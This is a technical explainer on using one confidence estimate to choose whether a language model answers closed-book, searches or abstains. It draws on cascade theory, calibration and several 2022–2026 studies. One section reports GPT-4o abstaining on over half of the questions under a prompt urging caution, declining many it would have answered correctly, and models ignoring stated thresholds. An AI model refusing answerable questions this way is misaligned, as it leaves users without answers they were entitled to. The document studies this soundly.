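# Can one confidence estimate decide when a language model answers, searches or abstains?

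## What are the three quantities, and how is one score made to stand for all of them?

A large language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Much of that writing states facts, so the model can answer many factual questions without outside help. Such answers are called closed-book, after exams taken without notes. Many systems can also send the question to a search engine or a document store and add the passages it returns to the model's input before the model answers. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or retrieval.

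A system can give a closed-book answer, search and then answer, or abstain. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) defines abstention broadly as refraining from a direct answer, which includes saying "I don't know" and pointing out that the question rests on a mistake. Wrong answers mislead people, searches take time and money, and abstaining may leave a user without an answer the system could have given.

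Three quantities are relevant to whether a model should answer, search or abstain. Answer confidence, written p0, is the estimated probability that the closed-book answer is correct. Search benefit is p1 − p0, where p1 is the probability that the answer given after a search is correct. It doesn't account for the resources the search uses. Answerability is whether the question, as asked, has a correct answer that someone could give.

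Search benefit can be negative, because a misleading page can turn a right answer into a wrong one. *Know Before You Fetch* (2026) measures this as a harm rate, the share of questions that a model answers correctly without retrieval and incorrectly with it. A rescue is the opposite, a question that the model answers incorrectly without retrieval and correctly with it. If searching on 100 questions rescues 20 answers and harms 5, the average benefit is 0.15.

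Four questions, with illustrative probabilities, show how the quantities combine. The award question comes from SimpleQA, and its recorded answer is Michio Sugeno. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA as a set of short factual questions designed to be hard for that year's models.

| Question | p0 | p1 | Search benefit | Answerable? | Sensible action |
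|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of France? | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 | Yes | Answer |
| Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010? | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.85 | Yes | Search |
| How many people crossed London Bridge on 3 March 1650? | 0 | 0 | 0 | No, nobody counted | Abstain |
| In which year did Albert Einstein win his second Nobel Prize? | 0 | 0 | 0 | No, he won only one | Abstain and correct the premise |

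A search might still improve the reply to the Einstein question by finding a page that lists his single prize. But p1 − p0 does not include that gain, because it counts only correct answers and no year is correct here.

The quantities also depend on different things. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention, treats answerability as a function of the question alone, a(x), and confidence as a function of the question and the proposed response, c(x, y). Its idealised system abstains outright if either value is zero. Search benefit also depends on what the search tool can find. Replacing a good index with a poor one lowers p1 but leaves p0 unchanged. For much the same reason, *BAPO* (2026), a paper on models that search repeatedly, describes whether an answer is within reach as decoupled from how uncertain the model appears to be.

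### The one-score rule

Estimating all three quantities takes work, and many systems estimate only answer confidence. They answer when it is high, search when it is middling, and abstain when it is low.

*Confidence-Aware Routing for Large Language Model Reliability Enhancement* (Nandakishor M, 2025) describes a rule very close to the three-way one. The system computes one confidence score before the model writes anything. At 0.75 or above, the model answers by itself. From 0.55 up to 0.75 the system retrieves documents, from 0.35 up to 0.55 it passes the query to a larger model, and below 0.35 it hands the query to a person. Removing the larger model and treating the handover to a person as an abstention gives the three-way rule.

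The paper is weak evidence that the rule works, because the model has only 360 million parameters and the confidence estimator was trained on just 72 examples. The low-confidence examples include requests for personal information and time-dependent queries, and the medium-confidence ones are matters of opinion. Accordingly, "what is my personal email address" scores below 0.20 and goes to a person, while "what's the best restaurant" scores 0.579 and triggers a search. The score therefore mixes what the model has learned with the type of question, and it is unclear where a question about an obscure recorded fact would fall on the scale.

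More often, a system uses only half of the rule, with two actions and one threshold. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) describes the half without search, in which the model either answers or abstains. The user picks a threshold τ. A correct answer earns 1 − τ points, a wrong answer loses τ, and an abstention earns nothing. At τ = 0.85, for example, a correct answer earns 0.15 points and a wrong one loses 0.85. If an answer has probability p of being correct, its expected score is p(1 − τ) − (1 − p)τ, which simplifies to p − τ. Answering therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining exactly when p exceeds τ.

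The other half of the rule chooses between answering and searching. In *Beyond Self-Knowledge*, Sah, Zhang and Lian (2026) ask a model for a provisional answer and a stated confidence, and they search whenever the confidence falls below a threshold. For each model, they chose the threshold that scored best on a separate set of validation questions, which was 0.9 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 1.0 for both GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. At 1.0, anything short of complete certainty triggers a search. Hardly anyone would arrive at that threshold by reasoning about probabilities and trade-offs.

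Using one score is appealing largely because a single threshold can control so much. *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) takes an uncertainty score directly from the model's token probabilities and shows that as the threshold rises, more questions skip the search and the accuracy of the answers given without one steadily drops. An operator can choose the threshold that suits the budget. The score also needs no preparation. *Knowledge Access Beats Model Size* (2026), which uses a similar score to choose between a cheap model and an expensive one, points out that it requires no training data, labels or additional classifier.

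Simple scores also seem to lose little accuracy. *Know Before You Fetch* cites a comparison of 35 methods in which simple uncertainty estimates often matched elaborate adaptive pipelines in answer quality and were more efficient. However, efficiency depends on what one measures. Sah and colleagues retrieved 20.4% fewer passages than a system that always searches, yet used 28.2% more tokens, because they obtained the confidence through an extra call to the model.

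Under the full rule, the table's question about the capital of France passes easily. With a lower cut-off such as 0.35, the system abstains on both the award question, at 0.10, and the London Bridge question, at 0, although a single search would settle the award question. A designer could reduce the lower cut-off to 0.05, which works here if the estimates are precise enough to tell 0.10 from 0. Whether a suitable cut-off exists in general depends on how the benefit of searching varies with confidence. The Einstein question raises a different problem, because the table shows the true probability and a system has only an estimate. Kirichenko and colleagues found that models from 2024 and early 2025 often gave definite answers to questions with false premises.

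### Where confidence scores come from

At each step a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of that exact string. Long strings get low probabilities even when they are good answers, so developers usually average over the length. *Knowledge Access Beats Model Size* takes the mean log-probability per token and rescales it so that 0 becomes a confidence of 1 and anything at or below −3 becomes a confidence of 0. A confidence of 0.50 on this scale corresponds to a mean log-probability of −1.5, or a typical token probability of about 0.22. It need not match any probability of practical interest, such as the chance that the answer is correct.

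Another approach is to ask the same question many times and see how often the answers agree. Wei and colleagues asked each question 100 times and used the frequency of the most common answer as the confidence. For OpenAI's o1-preview, the best of the models they tried, that frequency roughly matched the accuracy. They grouped answers by matching strings, which treats "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers even though they mean the same thing. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) explains that other methods group answers by meaning. Each sample requires another run of the model. The score is also coarse when there are few samples, as *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) notes. Ten samples, for example, can only give multiples of one tenth.

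One can also prompt the model for an answer and a percentage stating its confidence, which works even when the provider exposes only text. Wei and colleagues found that stated confidence rose with accuracy but that the models consistently overstated their confidence. Lin and colleagues report the same overconfidence more widely, along with a preference for high, round figures.

Finally, a developer who can inspect the model's internal activations can train a small classifier on them to predict whether the answer is right. This hidden-state classifier, which papers usually call a probe, adds very little computation to a single run. However, training it requires labelled examples, and many commercial providers don't give access to their models' activations.

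Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, note that one model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse. A finding about "the model's confidence" is therefore about one way of measuring it.

### Calibration and ranking

A score is calibrated if, at every confidence level, the share of right answers matches the confidence, so that about 70% of answers given a confidence of 0.7 are right. Ranking is a separate property. A score ranks well if right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones. The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one right answer and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC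 is the share of these bets that win, so 0.5 is a coin flip and 1.0 is perfect.

Suppose a model answers five questions. Its two right answers have confidences of 0.98 and 0.94, and its three wrong answers have 0.95, 0.91 and 0.90. The right answer has the higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer (the exception is 0.94 against 0.95), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83, which is fairly good. But the calibration is very poor, because the average confidence is about 0.94 and only 40% of the answers are right.

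The difference matters when someone sets a threshold. Take the scoring rule above with τ = 0.85. All five confidences exceed 0.85, so the system answers every question and scores 2 × 0.15 − 3 × 0.85 = −2.25, whereas abstaining on all five would have scored zero. If the developer uses questions with known answers to raise the threshold for answering to 0.96, the system answers one question correctly, abstains on the rest and earns 0.15. A score that ranks answers well can therefore be useful despite bad calibration, if someone tunes the threshold on data resembling the real questions. Conversely, a score of 0.40 for every answer would be perfectly calibrated on these five questions but useless for ranking them.

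Sah and colleagues found a milder form of the first pattern. GPT-5.5's stated confidence averaged 0.849, while its exact-match accuracy was 0.364. Exact match marks a correct answer as wrong if it is worded differently, so strict grading may explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it. Higher confidence still went with better final answers, though the rank correlation was a modest 0.276. Anyone building such a system has to measure these things themselves, because Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports for nine recent model families.

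Rescaling the scores can improve calibration, but it doesn't change AUROC if it preserves their order. Both calibration and AUROC also depend on which event the score is meant to predict. In the example, the event is that the closed-book answer is right. The same score could also be tested on whether low values identify questions the model would get right only with a search, or questions that have no answer. A score that does well on the first test may do badly on the others.

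### What "one score suffices" can mean

People who say that one score is enough may mean any of three things. The most specific claim is that closed-book confidence suffices, so a system can choose the right action by estimating p0 before any search and comparing it with two thresholds. The discussion from here on is about this claim unless otherwise stated.

Several authors give conceptual reasons to doubt that one score can stand for all three quantities. Li, Zhou and colleagues observe in *Confidence as Control* that a system deciding whether to search needs an estimate of the marginal value of retrieval, which is not answer confidence in the ordinary sense. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense separate uncertainty that comes from an ambiguous question, for which they recommend abstention, from uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge, for which they recommend retrieval or further training.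 Lin and colleagues draw a similar distinction, although they would have the system ask for clarification when the request is ambiguous. They conclude that a method which compresses both kinds of uncertainty into one scalar cannot by itself identify the right response. These arguments are sound as far as they go, but whether one score is enough in practice is an empirical question. Quantities with different definitions can still correlate closely enough for one to stand in for the others, and the comparison of 35 methods gives some reason to take that possibility seriously.

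A looser claim is that two thresholds on some single number are enough to choose the action, whatever the number measures. Without further restriction this is trivially true, because one could work out the best action by any method, assign 1 to answer, 0.5 to search and 0 to abstain, and then recover the action with two thresholds. The claim is informative only if the number comes from something simpler than the full decision.

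The system in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) measures uncertainty twice, though it is easy to mistake for one with a single score. It uses a model to grade other models' answers. If the grader's uncertainty is low enough, the system accepts the verdict. Otherwise it searches the web and has the model grade again using the evidence. It accepts the new verdict if the new uncertainty passes a second threshold, and abstains if it doesn't. The order of the actions is also different, because low initial confidence now leads to a search, and the system abstains only if the search doesn't help. A question-answering system built this way would correctly search for the award winner, but it would also run a fruitless search about London Bridge.

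The weakest claim is that one model suffices if it can produce several outputs. *Know2Guess* (2026) prompts a model for a decision, a confidence from 0 to 100, a final answer and a reason code, each on its own line. Sah and colleagues also have the model suggest whether to search, but they only log the suggestion and use confidence alone to choose the route. Self-RAG, as Li and colleagues describe it, trains a model to emit special tokens that mark whether to retrieve, whether a retrieved passage is relevant and supportive, and whether the resulting answer is useful. Using one model for several outputs requires less machinery, but it keeps the judgements separate, so its success would not show that closed-book confidence can replace them.

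## When would one score be enough in theory?

Assigning points to each outcome helps show when answer confidence alone can determine the best action. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1, an abstention earns nothing and each search deducts 0.1. The best action is the one with the highest expected score. These values are arbitrary, and a medical service would presumably penalise mistakes more heavily, but other values would mostly change the confidence thresholds for choosing each action.

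### Answering or abstaining

If the system has no search tool, these point values match the earlier scoring rule with τ = 0.5 and all points doubled. A closed-book answer has an expected score of 2p0 − 1 and abstaining scores 0, so the system should answer whenever p0 exceeds 0.5.

The idea is much older than language models. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, studied machines that read printed characters, which could be hard to identify because of poor printing or noise in the device. Chow looked for the system with the lowest expected risk, given a penalty for each consequence of its decisions, and for the one with the fewest errors at a given rejection rate. Under what researchers now call Chow's rule, the machine rejects a case when the probability of the most likely label is below a threshold. For example, if the penalty is 1 for an error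 and 0.2 for a rejection, the machine should choose a label only when that label's probability exceeds 0.8.

Inexact probabilities can still lead to the right decision. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are known exactly, which never happens in practice. But *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) observes that the decision depends only on which side of the threshold the probability falls. With a threshold of 0.8, confusing 0.88 with 0.96 doesn't change the decision. The loss from a wrong decision is also small near the threshold. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) shows that the expected loss from choosing wrongly between answering and abstaining is proportional to the distance between the confidence and the threshold. With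 the values used here, that threshold is 0.5 and the loss is twice the distance, so abstaining loses 0.1 when p0 is 0.55 and 0.9 when it is 0.95.

This choice therefore requires only a decent estimate of p0. The argument relies on abstention having the same value for every question, so that only p0 varies.

### Adding a search

The value of searching varies from question to question. If we assume for now that the system always answers after a search, the expected score of searching is 2p1 − 1 − 0.1, or 2p1 − 1.1. Here are four questions, two with a confidence of 0.3 and two with a confidence of 0.8.

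| p0 | p1 | Answer now | Search, then answer | Abstain | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9 | −0.4 | 0.7 | 0 | Search |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.4 | −0.5 | 0 | Abstain |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | Answer |
| 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.6 | 0.86 | 0 | Search |

The first question might be about an obscure prize with a good web page, and the second about a detail that nobody put online. The model is equally unsure of both, so a rule based only on p0 has to choose the same action for both, and that action will be wrong for one of them. The same is true of the two questions at 0.8.

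If the four questions are equally common, choosing the best action for each one earns 0.54 points per question on average. Abstaining at 0.3 and answering at 0.8 earns 0.30. The best rule based on p0 alone is to search every time, which earns 0.39. These questions were chosen to make the problem visible, and real questions with the same confidence may differ much less.

To decide whether to search, the system needs estimates of both the search benefit, p1 − p0, and the chance of success after search, p1. Searching beats answering when p1 − p0 is greater than 0.05. Replacing a wrong answer with a right one gains 2 points, so a rise of 0.05 in the chance of being right offsets the points deducted for searching. Searching beats abstaining when p1 is greater than 0.55.

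Answerability has no column in the table because it affects the score only through p0 and p1. If a question has no correct answer, both are zero, and the system should abstain without searching to avoid losing the 0.1. But a developer might give more credit for correctly saying that no answer exists than for saying "I don't know". The system would then have a fourth action, whose value would depend directly on answerability.

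### What the system can do after a search

A system that has searched and found nothing useful does not have to answer. Allowing it to abstain at that point makes searching more valuable, and it also means that the average p1 no longer determines how valuable. (Here p1 still means the probability of being right if the system always answers after searching.)

Suppose that for some kind of question, half of the searches lead to an answer that is 95% likely to be right, and half to an answer that is 5% likely to be right. The average p1 is 0.5, so searching and always answering has an expected value of −0.1. But if the system can tell the two outcomes apart, it can answer after a good search, for an expected 0.9, and abstain after a bad one, for 0. These average 0.45, and subtracting 0.1 for the search leaves 0.35.

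Suppose instead that every search on a question leads to an answer that is 50% likely to be right. Its p1 is also 0.5, but answering and abstaining are both worth 0 after the search, so the system loses 0.1 by searching. The two questions have the same average p1, but the values of searching on them differ by 0.45.

In general, a search is worth making if the average value of the best action after each possible result, minus a penalty for searching, exceeds the value of the best action available now. Decision theorists call this difference the value of information. *Value of Information* (2026), which traces the idea to Raiffa and Schlaifer's work of 1961, applies it to agents that can ask a user a clarifying question before committing to an action. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Service Agents*, use the same calculation for software that offers help nobody has requested.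 They note that a reply has no positive value as information if it leaves the agent's beliefs, its permissions and the value of its later actions unchanged.

A search can therefore be worth making even when the search benefit is zero. For the third question in the table, p0 and p1 are both 0.8. If the search never changes the answer but always reveals whether it is right, the system answers 80% of the time, always correctly, and abstains otherwise. That is worth 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, compared with 0.6 for answering straight away. Under the same assumption, searching on the second question is worth 0.2, so abstaining at once is no longer the best action.

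Search results are seldom that conclusive, but p1 − p0 will still tend to understate the value of searching in any system that can abstain afterwards. The size of the understatement depends on how well the system can judge its answer after reading the results. A system that couldn't tell the 95% answers from the 5% ones would be back at −0.1. The grading system built by Badshah, Emami and Sajjad can gain some of this extra value because it measures its uncertainty again after searching.

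### When confidence puts questions in the right order

Much of the theory of when confidence is enough comes from work on cascades. A cascade first runs a model that needs little compute, then passes some inputs on to one that needs more. This is called deferral, and it usually happens when the first model's confidence falls below a threshold. The rule doesn't factor in how well the second model will do, yet it often performs as well as more complicated methods. In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) set out to explain why, and to find where the rule fails.

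They first derived the best possible rule for two models. If an error carries a penalty of 1 and each call to the second model a penalty of c, the cascade should defer exactly when the second model's probability of being right exceeds the first model's by more than c. This generalises a result in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) for the case where deferring has no penalty. If p0 and p1 replace the two models' probabilities, the rule becomes the condition for preferring a search to an answer. Under the scoring above, an error scores 2 points less than a right answer and a search loses 0.1 points, so c is 0.05.

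Lemma 4.1 in the paper gives a condition under which confidence does just as well. Inputs can be ranked by the first model's probability of being right, or by that probability minus the second model's. If the two rankings agree, deferring the least confident inputs first gives the same accuracy as the optimal rule at every rate of deferral.

For searching, this means that p1 − p0 must always fall as p0 rises. Questions with the same p0 must also have the same p1, since otherwise they would tie when ranked by p0 but not when ranked by the benefit of searching. Consider three questions with p0 of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. If p1 is always 0.9, the benefits of searching are 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, so the least confident question gains the most. The order is still right if p1 is 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9, because the benefits are then 0.4, 0.25 and 0.1. But if p1 is 0.3, 0.75 and 1.0, the benefits are 0.1, 0.25 and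 0.2. A system that can search for only one question, and picks the one with the lowest p0, would then choose the question that benefits least.

Constant accuracy after deferral is sufficient but not necessary for the confidence rule to be optimal. It is enough for p1 to depend only on p0 and to rise more slowly than p0. A developer with one fixed search cost needs only that all the questions worth searching fall below some value of p0 and all the others above it, and the order within each group doesn't matter.

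Constant accuracy also connects cascades to Chow's rule. Jitkrittum and colleagues treat that rule as the special case in which the second model is always right. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) prove a slightly more general result in *Predict Responsibly*, that training a model to reject cases at a fixed penalty is equivalent to training it to hand them to someone whose expected loss is the same on every case. That loss can vary, as in their example of a model that detects melanoma and can pass patients to a doctor. If the model is inaccurate on melanomas that lack pigment, but the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should make the prediction itself, however low its confidence.

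Jitkrittum and colleagues tested the same idea with image classifiers. Their first model could recognise every category in the ImageNet collection. The second was trained on all the dog images and a varying fraction of the others. When that fraction was 100%, taking the second model's confidence into account helped little. When it was 4% or 2%, it helped substantially, because the ordinary confidence rule kept sending images of other things to a model trained mostly on dogs.

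In another experiment, they gave random labels to the training images from 10 or 25 of the 100 categories in a different collection. Neither model could do better than guessing on those categories, so deferring those images wasted calls to the larger model. In a third experiment, they trained both models on data in which some categories were much rarer than others and tested them on balanced data. The larger model did better than the first on the rare categories, so the first model's confidence was again a poor guide to when deferring would help.

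The specialist resembles a search index that covers only some topics. A company's document store may answer any question about its products but none about employment law, even if the language model's confidence is equally low on both. The noisy labels resemble questions that no source can answer, so low confidence triggers searches that cannot succeed.

The analogy is imperfect because a second classifier looks at the same image and makes its own prediction, whereas a search gives extra text to the same language model, which may ignore it or be misled by it. When labels are random, two classifiers are still occasionally right, but a question with no correct answer has a p1 of exactly zero. The cascade also cannot abstain. All the experiments used images, so they show that the failures can occur but provide little evidence of how common they are when language models search.

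The same paper shows that a system can avoid some of these failures without running the second model first. The researchers trained a small network to predict the gain from deferring from the first model's output alone. In one version, each training example was labelled 1 if deferring rescued a wrong answer, −1 if it harmed a right one and 0 otherwise. The average label is the second model's probability of being right minus the first model's, which corresponds to the search benefit. The network received the first model's probabilities for every category, not just the highest, so it could learn that a picture probably showed some kind of dog even when the breed was uncertain. It beat the confidence rule in all three kinds of experiment. *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence* (2025) trains a similar predictor to recognise inputs that the small model gets wrong and the large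 one gets right, so its target counts rescues but not harms.

When the second model had seen 8% of the non-dog images, however, its advantage was harder to predict, and one version of the network fitted its training data closely but did not generalise. If nothing known beforehand predicts where the second model will succeed, the best estimate of its accuracy is a constant, and the learned rule reduces to the confidence rule. Confidence can therefore be the best guide available even when p1 varies a lot, if nobody can predict the variation. Experiments are needed to determine whether language models can predict it.

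### Three actions and two differences

A cascade of this kind chooses between two actions, so one difference in value decides the matter. With answering, searching and abstaining there are two: how much better answering is than abstaining, and how much better searching is than abstaining. (The difference between answering and searching follows by subtraction.)

Each question can be plotted as a point on a graph, with the first difference on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical axis. Abstaining is best in the lower left quarter, where both differences are negative. A diagonal divides the rest of the graph, with searching best above it and answering best below it. One number generally cannot locate a point on the graph, but it can if all the questions lie along a curve, because the position along the curve then determines both differences. Two thresholds are enough if the curve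 passes through the abstaining, searching and answering regions once each, in that order.

LookOut, an experimental scheduling assistant from the 1990s, used one probability to choose among three actions. Horvitz explains in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* that it read the email a user had opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked the user, or prepared a calendar entry. Each action had one value if the user wanted help and another if not, so its expected value was a straight line when plotted against the probability. An unwanted question is less of a nuisance than an unwanted appointment, but when the user wants the appointment, asking first is a little worse than preparing it. The three lines therefore cross in an order that gives two thresholds, with doing nothing best below the lower one, asking best between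 them, and preparing the entry best above the upper one.

Tang and colleagues extend this to any finite number of actions. Suppose every action's value changes linearly with the same probability, and the actions have a fixed order in which the slopes never decrease. Then raising the probability never moves the best choice to an earlier action. They warn that a fixed threshold may not be optimal when the actions differ in other ways, since offering help can be a bad idea just because the help would be poor.

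For a language model, the corresponding probability is p0, the chance that the closed-book answer is right. Answering is worth 2p0 − 1, which is linear in p0, and abstaining is worth the same at every p0. The value of searching is also linear in p0 if search corrects every wrong answer with the same probability r and makes every right answer wrong with the same probability h. The chance of being right after searching is then p1 = r(1 − p0) + (1 − h)p0.

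For example, if r = 0.4 and h = 0, then p1 = 0.4 + 0.6p0. If the system always answers after searching, it should abstain when p0 is below 0.25, search when p0 is between 0.25 and 0.875, and answer when p0 is above 0.875. The three-way rule is exactly right in this case, and the system needs only p0 to apply it.

But the rule assumes that r is about the same for every question. On the earlier question about the IEEE award, a system with a lower threshold of 0.25 would abstain, even though a search would be worth 0.8 points.

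The lower threshold also disappears easily. If searches do no harm and correct more than 55% of wrong answers, searching beats abstaining at any confidence level. If accuracy after a search is constant, which is convenient in a cascade, the system never has a use for all three actions. For example, it should never abstain if p1 is always 0.9, and never search if p1 is always 0.5. Being able to abstain after a search can also remove the lower threshold. In the example with r = 0.4, a system that could always recognise a bad result would gain at least 0.3 from searching, so it should never abstain beforehand. Abstaining immediately at low confidence makes sense mainly when searches are expensive or when low confidence also predicts that the search will fail.

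Cascades of language models provide some evidence for the second possibility. *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (Zellinger, Liu and Thomson, 2025) uses almost the same three-way rule, with a larger model in place of the search. The researchers let the small model abstain because small and large models tend to make mistakes on the same questions, so a very low score from the small one suggests that the large one is more likely to be wrong too.

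They compared this with cascades in which only the last model could abstain, using a loss that combined errors, cost and abstentions. Early abstention reduced the loss by an average of 2.2% over six benchmarks, but the effect varied. Costs fell by 13.0% and errors by 5.0%, while abstentions rose by 4.1%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, early abstention cut the loss by 12.1% for one pair of Llama models and raised it by 11.8% for a pair of Qwen models. On TriviaQA, the benchmark closest to ordinary factual questions, several of the cascades tested did slightly worse with early abstention.

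In principle, early abstention can't increase loss, because setting the small model's abstention threshold to zero switches it off. The increases in loss probably come from choosing the thresholds with only about 300 examples. The average gain suggests that questions for these cascades lie near enough to a suitable curve for the three-way rule to be useful. The researchers did not test how much better a system might do by estimating the larger model's success separately. A search may also fail on different questions than a larger model would, since it can find facts that neither model learned.

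Real questions will be scattered around any such curve, but not all of the scatter matters. For cascades, Jitkrittum and colleagues show that the loss from a wrong decision is proportional to the difference in value between the two actions. The same is true when choosing between answering and abstaining. In the table of four questions, searching unnecessarily on the third loses only 0.1, while abstaining on the first loses 0.7. One score can therefore work well if questions with the same confidence usually call for the same action, even when their values of p1 differ, or if the wrong action is only slightly worse. It does badly if many low-confidence questions are like the first two in the table, where searching gains 0.7 on the first and loses 0.5 on the second.

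## How well does confidence govern the choice between answering and abstaining?

Without a search tool, a system only has to compare p0 with a threshold, so a single score is most likely to work here. It can still fail if the estimate of p0 is poor, or if the estimate is good but has little effect on what the model does. In the second case, improving the estimate won't help.

### P(True) and P(IK)

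*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced two confidence estimates that researchers still use. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "true" when it is shown a question with its own proposed answer and asked whether that answer is true or false. P(IK), short for "I know", estimates the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, and needs no proposed answer. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each question and trained an extra output of the model to predict the share that were correct.

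Suppose a model gives one answer half the time and another the other half, and only one of them is right. P(IK) should be 0.5, whereas P(True) should ideally be 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one. P(True) can also use the answer itself as evidence, but the model has to write that answer first.

Both estimates can be good. With the largest model (52 billion parameters), P(IK) trained on TriviaQA had an AUROC of 0.864 on new TriviaQA questions and was well calibrated. The same classifier scored only 0.606 on LAMBADA, a story-completion task. Adding LAMBADA and other tasks to the training raised that to 0.853, so the model had the relevant information, but the classifier had not learned to use it from TriviaQA alone.

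Kadavath and colleagues also checked whether P(IK) reflects what a particular model knows or just how hard a question is. They compared two models trained on different text. On questions that only one model got right, each model's average P(IK) was 5 to 7 points higher on the ones it got right than on the ones the other model got right. Most of the signal may therefore reflect general difficulty. This hardly matters for setting a threshold, as long as the estimate is accurate.

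P(IK) also rose when the researchers supplied a source. The model's P(IK) was 18% when it was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. It rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question, although the training had included no such articles. P(IK) also rose on average across TriviaQA questions, and by more when the article was short. Once an article is supplied, though, P(IK) estimates the chance of answering correctly from that article instead of p0. That chance is closer to p1, and the estimate is available only after someone has found the article.

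### Do models act on their confidence?

A model can have a good confidence estimate and still base its decision on something else. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested for this in four phases in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options. In phase 1, the models had to choose one, and the researchers recorded the probability each model gave its choice, rescaled to improve calibration. In phase 2, the models saw the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. The researchers could then use confidence from phase 1 to predict abstention in phase 2, knowing that the option to abstain had not affected that confidence.

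GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right in phase 1. In phase 2 it abstained on 56.6%, got 30.0% right and got 13.4% wrong. The researchers used logistic regression to predict which questions it would decline, and compared confidence with three other explanations:

| Predictor, used alone | How they measured it | Pseudo-R² |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Rescaled probability of the option chosen in phase 1 | 0.106 |
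| Difficulty | Share of 20 GPT-4o runs, with the options shuffled, that were right | 0.019 |
| Topic and wording | Ten components of a numerical representation of the question | 0.017 |
| Retrieval score | Similarity between the question and text from Wikipedia articles | 0.005 |

Confidence predicted abstention far better than the alternatives did, as measured by pseudo-R², which is 0 when a predictor doesn't help and 1 when it predicts every decision. With all the predictors in one regression, the standardised effect of confidence was still about ten times that of any other. An increase of 0.1 in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points. Confidence also predicted abstention in Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B.

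However, even the full set of predictors reached a pseudo-R² of only 0.139. Pseudo-R² tends to be low even for useful models, but much of GPT-4o's behaviour remained unexplained. The retrieval control is also crude. Retrieval returned no article for 32% of the questions, and the score measures similarity of topic, not whether the text contains the answer. The control therefore provides little evidence about whether abstention depends on how easily a search could answer the question.

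GPT-4o was also not very good at choosing which questions to decline. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 69.1%, only 5.4 points higher than when it answered everything. Comparing the two phases suggests it would have got about 60% of the declined questions right. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, the option to abstain reduced its average score from 0.27 to 0.17. Abstaining this much raises the average only if a wrong answer loses at least about 1.5 times what a right answer gains. The prompt may be partly responsible, because it included an instruction to be "safe" and a warning that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them did.

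GPT-4o's confidence score was also less informative than it first appears. Kumaran and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.90 when describing the calibration, but their supplementary results give 0.746 for the 1,000 test questions, which is more consistent with the small gain in accuracy.

### Changing confidence directly

In phase 3, the researchers intervened on Gemma's internal activations. They picked 25 questions on which the model strongly preferred its best answer to abstaining, and 25 on which the preference was weak. They computed the difference between the average activations on the two sets, then added or subtracted this vector while the model worked on 500 other questions. The abstention rate was 66.5% at the strongest setting in one direction and 7.0% at the strongest in the other, compared with roughly 28% without the intervention.

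This is good evidence that something in those activations causes abstention. It is less clear that the cause is confidence in the answer, because the vector also reflects how attractive the option to abstain was. The paper attributes 67% of the effect to a shift in probability from abstaining to the real options, and 26% to a change in how confidence maps to the decision. But the model always picked the option with the highest probability, so moving probability away from abstention is nearly the same as abstaining less.

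Each model also rated its confidence in words, on a ten-step scale. These ratings barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.60. Yet they helped predict abstention in all four models, even after the regression accounted for token-probability confidence. The models therefore seem to act partly on a self-assessment that is only weakly related to whether they are right.

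In phase 4, the prompt told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a given threshold, which ranged from 0 to 100%. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but they did not follow the instruction exactly. At 80% confidence, GPT-4o should have answered whenever the threshold was lower than 80%, but it abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46%. The first version of the prompt had little effect on Gemma, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at the 100% threshold. Gemma's result therefore reflects a prompt selected for its effect rather than a typical one.

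### Following a stated threshold

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found much weaker control in small open models. The main tests used short factual questions and 12 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, from three training stages of four model families. The prompt stated a threshold t and Kalai and colleagues' proposed scoring rule, which gives 1 point for a right answer, t for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. Subtracting t from every score gives the scoring rule described earlier, so the model should answer only when p0 exceeds t.

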